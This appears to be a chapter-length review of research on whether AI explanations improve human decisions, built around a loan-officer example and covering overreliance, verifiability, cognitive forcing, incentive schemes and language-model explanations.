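Suppose loan officers review 100 past applications and judge whether each borrower repaid. The model predicts 80 of the outcomes correctly, and officers working alone get 75 right. Officers who see the model's predictions accept 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. They therefore get 76 right out of the 80 cases where the model is correct. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction means choosing the right one, so they also get 6 of the other 20 cases right, for a total of 82.

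The bank then adds an explanation to each prediction, which makes the predictions more convincing. Officers now accept 98% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, so their total of correct decisions falls to 78.4 + 3 = 81.4.

| Officers with explained predictions, compared with | Calculation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with no help | 81.4 − 75 | +6.4 |
| Officers who see the prediction alone | 81.4 − 82 | −0.6 |
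| The better of officers alone and model alone | 81.4 − 80 | +1.4 |

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. The first also includes the benefit of seeing the prediction. The third measures human–AI synergy, and a positive result supports using a person and a model together, even if the explanation is useless.

With two options, a person's accuracy is

a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

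where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. The explanation in the example raises r by 3 points and w by 15, which changes accuracy by 3a − 15(1 − a) points. The result is a loss if the model is less than about 83% accurate and a gain if it is more accurate than that. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same explanation would raise the officers' score from about 91.8 to 93.9. They would score 95 by accepting everything.

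Many early successes fit this pattern. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight studies in which explanations had seemed to help. These are four of them:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |
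| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In all eight, the model would have done better without the person. The explanations may have helped people understand the model, or only led them to defer to it more often.

### Averages over many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments from 27 articles. In every experiment, people classified cases and were scored on the share they got right. To compare results across tasks, Haag divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation of people's scores.

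People who saw a model's predictions with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). At that difference, an average person with explained predictions would do better than about 70% of people without help. But they performed only 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16) than people who saw the predictions without explanations. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, that gain is less than one percentage point.

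Even the gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped after assignment. The gain over the model's output alone was 0.28 in experiments at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure is not statistically significant.

No type of explanation was reliably better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could help or harm people a little. Results also varied between experiments, and some explanations may work well for particular tasks. Haag measured only accuracy, so the analysis doesn't show whether explanations make people faster or teach them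 something they can use later.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested for synergy, where people working with a model do better than either alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) summarises and reanalyses the meta-analysis. On average, people working with a model did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the model at the task, and worse than the model alone when the model was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence produced synergy. According to Berger and colleagues, synergy is well documented when software statistically combines independent human and model judgements. But problems arise when people have to decide for themselves how much weight to give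 the model.

Berger and colleagues suspected that most participants had no chance to learn this. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no outcome feedback, meaning that nobody told participants the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback. The reanalysis found a marked difference among studies with explanations:

| Studies with explanations | Results | Synergy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
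|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. This fits the finding that feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

But the comparison is correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the two sets of studies may differ in other ways. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is one of the ten with feedback, and its three tasks supply 36 of that group's 98 results. They chose models about as accurate as the participants, which makes synergy easier with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues checked the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded by adding them to the analysis one at a time, and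 the direction of the effect stayed the same. The interval for explanations with feedback still includes zero.

The bank would also find it hard to give officers feedback, because it learns outcomes late and only for approved loans. Officers could still practise on old loans whose outcomes are known.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants could not do well by simply deferring to the model. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They picked cases so that the model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right.

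About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, while others saw the model's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME had identified as influential. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, because no software could produce reasonable ones at the time. Everyone learned the right answer after each case.

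People working with the model did better on every task than either people or the model alone. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%, while people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%. Also highlighting the influential words didn't raise the score further (88%), and explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other two tasks. Replacing LIME's highlights with passages chosen by one of the researchers didn't help either, so the poor quality of automatic explanations can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

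The averages combine two opposite effects. In the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's chosen answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanation made them more likely to accept the answer in both cases, like the loan officers in the example. But in the book reviews, explanations of the chosen answer improved people's performance on the model's errors by 5%. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became more careful after seeing obvious mistakes.

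Asking users whether explanations are helpful doesn't show whether the explanations improve their decisions. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw a researcher's highlights, shown for both answers when the model was unsure, called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only the model's answer and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

### Whether people can check the answer

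In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer, and that most explanations don't help because they don't allow this. In one of their examples, a person has to say whether any route through a maze leads to the exit. If the model only answers "yes", the person can either believe it or solve the maze. If the model also draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

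An explanation's appearance matters less than what it lets the reader check. A reader can check a model's answer about where Albert Einstein was born from one highlighted sentence, if the sentence names the town and comes from a trusted encyclopedia. Highlighting isn't enough to check whether a film review is positive. A reviewer may praise the special effects in the first line and call the film terrible in the last, so highlighting only the praise would make a wrong answer look well supported.

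Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from published studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people in those studies also achieved synergy with only the model's answer and confidence. This pattern strongly favours the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. Whether an explanation "allows verification" is a matter of degree, so it would be easy to judge the ones that had worked more generously.

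Many explanations can at best reveal that the model has gone wrong. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. But such obvious faults are rare, because models often make mistakes for reasons that sound sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a doctor who rejects its answer may make a mistake. Even a doctor who avoids this mistake still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

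On this account, loans are a difficult case. A loan officer can't verify from the screen that someone will default next year, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened. The officer can verify some of the facts behind the estimate, such as whether the recorded income covers only the winter months. A bar chart showing that income affected the estimate might prompt that check, but the officer would need the payslips to carry it out.

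The theory also gives faithfulness a smaller role. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help with a single decision even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. But someone who wants to know how the model will treat the next thousand applicants needs a faithful explanation.

### The effort of checking

People may not check a model's answer even when they could. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, which comes only when the model is wrong.

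Suppose a correct maze earns 50 cents, and the model is right four times out of five. Catching every error is then worth an average of 10 cents per maze. For someone who values a minute at 10 cents, spending two minutes solving each maze costs 20 cents, which is too much. If the model draws its route, following the line might take 20 seconds, or about 3 cents. Solving the one maze in five where the route is wrong adds an average of 4 cents. Checking is then worthwhile, because it costs about 7 cents per maze and gains 10. With a reward of one cent per maze, neither strategy is worth the time, and the person would do best to accept the model's answer.

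Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to choose the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated model that was right 80% of the time. When the model was wrong, the route it drew went through a wall.

In the first study, highlighting the route reduced overreliance and made people more accurate in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It did not reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, although the researchers had expected a benefit in the 25 by 25 mazes. Small mazes are quick to solve without help, so the route saves little work.

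In the second study, some people got the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn on the maze, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the third, 15 people saw the rest of the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and the explanations were easier to read.

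These experiments show that overreliance can be avoided, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible error that anyone could recognise. A feature attribution for a mistaken loan estimate contains no such error. It can look the same whether the estimate is right or wrong, so making it easier to read might only make it more persuasive. The effort account and the verification account therefore complement each other, because an explanation has to make checking easy and also contain something to check.

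If people weigh the effort of checking a model's output against the benefit, that is also a reason to doubt results from online workers, who earn little for being right. A loan officer whose mistakes cost the bank thousands has more to gain from checking, but may have 40 more applications to get through that day.

### Intuition and similar cases

When people can't check an answer directly, they compare it with what they already believe. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while making predictions. Some predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and others predicted a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first answered 16 cases alone, then answered them again with a model's predictions. Half of the cases came with feature attributions,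 and half came with the two most similar cases from the training data, including the model's predictions and the correct answers for both.

Participants overrode the model for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, such as a participant who knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Others disagreed with the weight the model gave to a feature. Others saw a sign that the model was unreliable on that kind of case, such as when it had been wrong about two similar people.

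| Average accuracy | No model | Predictions with feature attributions | Predictions with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The model was right on 62.5% of these cases, so the similar cases were associated with synergy on both tasks. They seem to have worked mainly by the third route. When a participant was right at first and the model was wrong, the participant kept their own answer 13 times out of 15 if the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 11 times out of 23 otherwise. With feature attributions, people with weak views tended to defer to the model. One said that the highlighted words made them "think less".

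Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory, and caution is warranted because the study was small and most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning. The study also had no group that saw the predictions without explanations, so the gain from 61% to 71% corresponds to the first of the three comparisons. The researchers included extra cases that the model got wrong, so overriding the model was more likely than usual to be right.

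A larger experiment did not find the same benefit. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs. People answered first, then saw advice from a model that was right 58% of the time, and then could change their answer. This design measures two sides of reliance separately: how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's right one, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the model was wrong.

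| Shown with the model's advice | Final accuracy | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.9% | 41% | 89% |
| Important parts of the photograph | 65.5% | 33% | 84% |
| Two similar photographs | 65.4% | 49% | 79% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50% | 73% |

No type of explanation improved reliance, and people who saw similar photographs were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. An important difference from the earlier study may be that these photographs had no labels. Participants could see that the birds looked alike but not whether the model had identified them correctly, so they had no sign that the model was unreliable. Nobody has confirmed this by removing only the labels from the study by Chen and colleagues, and the two experiments also differ in their tasks and participants.

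Showing the loan officer ten similar borrowers is probably more useful if the screen also shows which of them repaid and what the model had predicted for each. A list of influential features doesn't contain that information.

Recording the first answer matters because the traditional measure of overreliance counts how often people end up agreeing with a wrong model. An officer who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as overreliant. Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the traditional measure, ten compared first and final answers as in the bird experiment, and two used a related method based on odds. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance, through explanations or other means, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect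 in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced loan officers.

### What an ideal participant could achieve

People can use a model well and still get poor results. Suppose two borrowers submit identical applications, the model predicts that both will repay, and a loan officer accepts both predictions. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, then under the usual definition the officer relied on the model appropriately in the first case and overrelied on it in the second, although the officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge the officer's strategy, which is sound if the officer follows the model whenever it is more likely than the officer to be right.

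*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It considers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the model's, and determines how an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose between the two.

In a new example with 100 loans, the model judges 80 correctly and an officer judges 70 correctly. They agree on 70 loans and are both right on 60 of those. Of the 30 loans they disagree on, 20 involve ordinary applicants, and the model is right on 17 of them. The other 10 involve seasonal workers, and the officer is right on 7 of them.

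| Who chooses between the two answers | Disagreements in which they follow the model | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the model | 30 | 80 |
| The ideal decision-maker, who follows it only for ordinary applicants | 20 | 84 |
| Officer 1, who follows it for all ordinary applicants and half the seasonal workers | 25 | about 82 |
| Officer 2, who follows it in 20 disagreements picked at random | 20 | about 77 |

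The most anyone can gain from having both answers is 4 correct decisions (84 − 80). Officer 1 relies on the model too much and loses half of that gain. Officer 2 relies on it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but does much worse, because this officer accepts its answer in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this second kind of loss "discrimination loss". Training officers to be generally more sceptical of the model would help Officer 1 but not Officer 2.

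If the application didn't show who was a seasonal worker, even the ideal decision-maker could do no better than follow the model every time and score 80. Berger and colleagues summarise a broader version of this objection, which Hullman, Kale and Hartline made in 2025. Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments don't give participants the information to identify the right answer, so researchers can learn little about human bias from the results. Guo and colleagues found an example when they reanalysed a well-known experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the human answers, so synergy was practically impossible whatever the explanations showed.

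The objection doesn't apply to every explanation that failed. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the logic questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that an ideal decision-maker could have done far better on them than the participants did. The participants relied on the model somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the model's answer on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because almost every case in such an experiment is different and the researchers have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known. A second, more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

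Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognize when the model tends to succeed or fail, as well as describe how it reached an answer. In the bank's earlier test, the model was correct for 60% of seasonal workers and 93.7% of everyone else. An officer who saw those two figures next to an application could use them to decide whether to review it more closely.

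## Interfaces designed to make people check a model's answer

A loan officer may accept the model's estimate without looking at anything else on the screen, including any figures on where the model tends to fail. Some interfaces try to prevent this by making checking harder to skip. Others reward checking or try to make it easier.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts people as they decide, so that they think the case through instead of going with a first impression. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this for doctors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for people receiving a model's advice. In one, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

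The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated model suggested both, and explained its replacements by how much carbohydrate they would cut and how similar they would taste. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the simpler comparison designs, the advice and explanation appeared at once.

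| Picking the ingredient to replace | No model | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the model was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the model's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, and the three versions did about equally well. But people still did much worse on the meals the model got wrong than people who had never seen its advice. Forcing also did not significantly change accuracy over all meals. Since the model was wrong about a quarter of them, the table implies that accuracy on the rest was about 72% when the advice appeared at once and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people seem to have rejected more of the model's correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

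The bank's model is right 92% of the time. If forcing changed officers' accuracy by the same amounts, they would gain 19 points on the 8% of applications the model gets wrong and lose 5 points on the rest, making them about 3 points worse overall. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forms of forcing only on the few cases where they are likely to help. The software would then have to predict which cases those are, for example from the model's uncertainty.

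The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the model was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredients from 8% to 29% in the half who enjoyed effort more, and from 9% to 26% in the other half. The share of fully correct answers, which also required the best replacement, rose significantly only in the first half (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% in the other). Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy mental effort, and could widen the gap between the two groups. But they tested each half separately, which doesn't establish that one gained more than the other.

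The people who enjoyed effort disliked forcing. They trusted the system less with it (3.6 out of 5, down from 3.9) and were less keen to use the system often, while the other half rated both kinds of design about the same. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a commentator who expects professionals in medicine or law to put up with the extra effort, but consumers to abandon systems that demand it.

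Forcing does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from a model's recommendations. Holding back part of the explanation is a milder form of forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested it on finding shortest paths (264 participants) and correcting short texts (210 participants). People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since anyone can add up the lengths along a path when the whole path is shown.

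### Questions about a plan

Many language-model tools show the user a plan before or alongside a long piece of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find faults. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group was asked to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another was asked how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

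The assumptions group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the what-if group, although users rated the what-if questions more helpful. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking either kind of question is better than asking none.

The results on accuracy also conflict. The assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately in the simple comparison, but least accurately in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. Similarly, the tasks with planted errors were harder in the simple comparison but easier in the model. One possible cause is that right and wrong answers were swapped in one of the analyses. Ghosh and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but the raw data would show whether it is correct.

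### Paying for independent answers

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues treated checking as a cost that people weigh against its benefit. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use similar reasoning to work out what a bonus for independent answers should be. In their model, a person who cares only about the payoff accepts the advice if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

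P_AI is the model's chance of being right and P_H is the person's own. A correct decision earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and working out the answer independently takes effort worth λ.

Suppose an officer gains £2 for a correct decision, loses £2 for a wrong one, and would give up 40p to avoid the effort of a full review. The last term is then 0.4/4, or 0.1. If the officer would be right 80% of the time, they do better to accept any estimate with at least a 70% chance of being right. A bonus of λ/P_H, here 50p, for each correct answer the officer reaches independently cancels the effect of the effort. It is less clear that the bank should want this, because the officer's time also costs the bank money.

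Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds of bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, people saw the model's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or sort the photograph themselves. The maximum pay was the same in all three groups.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
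| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay if the person had chosen to solve it | None | 3p | 6p, only where the model was unsure |
| Accepted the model's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the model's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, partly because some people gamed the scheme. They chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the model's answer to collect the bonus. Not every match was gaming, since people can honestly agree with the model, but matches were much more common with a flat bonus than without one.

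The targeted bonus helped most on the photographs it was meant for, those that people usually classify better than the model does, where it raised accuracy from about 50% to 57%. Holstein and colleagues call this gain and the small overall gain statistically significant, but their test gives much stronger results than an ordinary one would with 60 people per group. Based on the effect sizes they report, an ordinary test would give a p-value above 0.5 for the overall gain and about 0.17 for the larger one.

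People offered the targeted bonus reported more mental effort and finished fewer photographs, so they got about 15 right in five minutes, compared with 16 in the group without a bonus. A bank would find it hard to award such a bonus because it learns outcomes late and only for approved loans.

### Questions people ask, and questions they don't

A designer can let users ask for the explanation they need instead of pushing every user to think harder. TalkToModel, for example, lets people question a machine-learning model in ordinary language. According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), research has found that such systems can improve people's performance on tasks, but the systems rely on users knowing what to ask.

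Designers can prepare for this with a question bank, a list of questions that users of AI systems tend to have, grouped by the kind of explanation that would answer them. Liao, Gruen and Miller published an influential one in *Questioning the AI* (2020), after interviewing people who design AI products. It includes questions about the data, the model's accuracy and its general logic, as well as why it gave one output and not another. For the bank, part of such a list might look like this:

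| Reader | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | A counterfactual explanation |
| Loan officer | Why is this estimate so high? | A feature attribution |
| Loan officer | How often is the model wrong about people like this? | Accuracy on the relevant slice |
| Head of lending | How does risk change as debt rises? | A curve from a GAM |

A needs study shows which of these questions matter to a particular group of readers. The designer interviews them or watches them work, then checks whether they can answer their questions with a draft of the interface. Hong and colleagues, for example, learned from interviews that sales representatives at a bank wanted to know how to get a refused loan approved.

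People don't always ask the questions that would reveal a mistake. An officer who doesn't know that the model fails on seasonal workers has no reason to ask about it, so the interface should show a warning about this without waiting for a question.

People may also avoid explanations they could easily open. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) draw on the psychology of information seeking to argue that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. People misjudge all three. A loan officer who finds the model usually right may see no point in reading its explanations, and one who has used it for months may wrongly believe they know how it works. Someone who has just approved a large loan may not want to open a panel headed "limitations".

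A user might also do the opposite and keep asking why a forecast is bad, as if understanding it could change the outcome, when the causes are beyond anyone's control. Beretta and Rinzivillo present no new data, so their argument is mainly a source of predictions to test. A bank could test one by recording how often officers open the explanation and whether they do so more often when the model is wrong.

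### A clinical system that answers questions

Designers of medical systems have begun to combine conventional explanations with a language model that doctors can question. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts diabetes. A conventional classifier makes the prediction, and LIME ranks the features behind it. A language model then looks up passages in a medical reference collection, makes its own prediction, writes an explanation and answers doctors' follow-up questions.

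To avoid misleading text, the system shows the language model's explanation only when the two models agree. The classifier was right about 75% of patients and the language model about 71%, and they agreed on 82%. These figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 patients:

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only the classifier right | Only the language model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
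| Patients | 64 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Explanation shown | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Of the classifier's 25 errors, 18 would come with a fluent explanation that supports them. The classifier is wrong more often when the explanation is missing (7 of 18 cases, or 39%) than when it appears (18 of 82, or 22%), so a missing explanation is some warning. But a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation would still accept most of the classifier's errors.

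Even when both models are right, the explanation may contain a mistake. In Mannocci and colleagues' example, the patient has diabetes, and the language model gives that diagnosis on the grounds that a glucose reading of 187 is far above the normal range of 70 to 99. That range applies to people who have fasted, but the dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink. By the usual criteria for that test, 187 indicates prediabetes, not diabetes. A doctor who knows how the measurement was made could catch the mistake, but the references attached to the explanation would make it look well supported.

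The published tests cover only the models' predictions. No doctors used the system, so nobody knows whether they would ask useful questions or notice such mistakes.

### Plain-language text beside a chart

A simpler use of a language model is to write a short text beside a chart that readers find difficult. In an August 2026 experiment, Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated two statements from 1 to 5 each time.

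| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both increases were statistically significant, and the gains were larger among people who had used explanation tools less often. In an earlier run with 63 people and text by GPT-4o, the ratings rose by similar amounts (0.43 and 0.30).

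The first rating measures perceived understanding, which can rise while actual understanding stays the same. The researchers could have measured actual understanding by asking participants to predict the model's output for a new case, or by reversing the meaning of one bar in the text and counting how many people noticed. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend tests of comprehension, error detection and reliance for high-stakes uses.

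The trust rating isn't evidence of better decisions either, because a loan officer who trusted every estimate more would also accept more of the wrong ones. The participants made no decisions that the researchers could score.

Some of the added trust may have had little to do with the charts. The language model had instructions to mention relevant accuracy improvements from earlier studies, so in the text about the circuit board it wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the method, but a reader could accept it without understanding the heatmap.

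People spent only about 5% longer on pages with several added paragraphs of text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have made the charts quicker to read, or many people may have skimmed it.

This reliance on ratings is common. Truss and colleagues cite surveys which found that most research on explanations prioritizes technical measures over users' comprehension. Two studies of language models that put explanations into words also used ratings. One, with 56 participants, measured qualities such as clarity and ease of use, and the other measured how convincing the texts were. A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction would score well on the second measure but harm the people who relied on it.

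### Steps laid out for checking

Language models can also present their reasoning in a form meant to make errors easier to find. Schröppel's format for maths problems divides the reasoning into linked steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and partial result. A user who finds a mistake can comment on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.

The experiment, reported in August 2026, had 80 people each check four solutions by Llama 3.3 70B, two right and two wrong. One group saw the structured steps and the other saw ordinary written reasoning.

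| | Structured steps (37 people) | Ordinary reasoning (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 | 24 |
| Wrong solutions fixed through their feedback, on average | 36% | 60% |

People preferred the structured steps but did not judge the solutions any better with them. Guessing on the judging task would have scored 50%. The differences in judging and fixing solutions were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the layout made people worse at either. It also doesn't support the idea that people who feel more able to check a solution check it better.

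Length may be part of the problem. The structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, because each step had to repeat the information needed to check it.

Another possible reason is that people check each step but not whether the first one matches the question. Suppose the problem asks for the simple interest on £6,000 at 5% a year over 30 months. The first step gives the period as three years, the second calculates £300 a year, and the third multiplies by three to get £900 instead of £750. The second and third steps contain no errors of their own, so a reader who checks only those will approve the answer. To find the mistake, the reader has to compare the first step with the question. An interface could show the relevant sentence from the question next to the first step, or ask the reader to enter the period before showing the solution.
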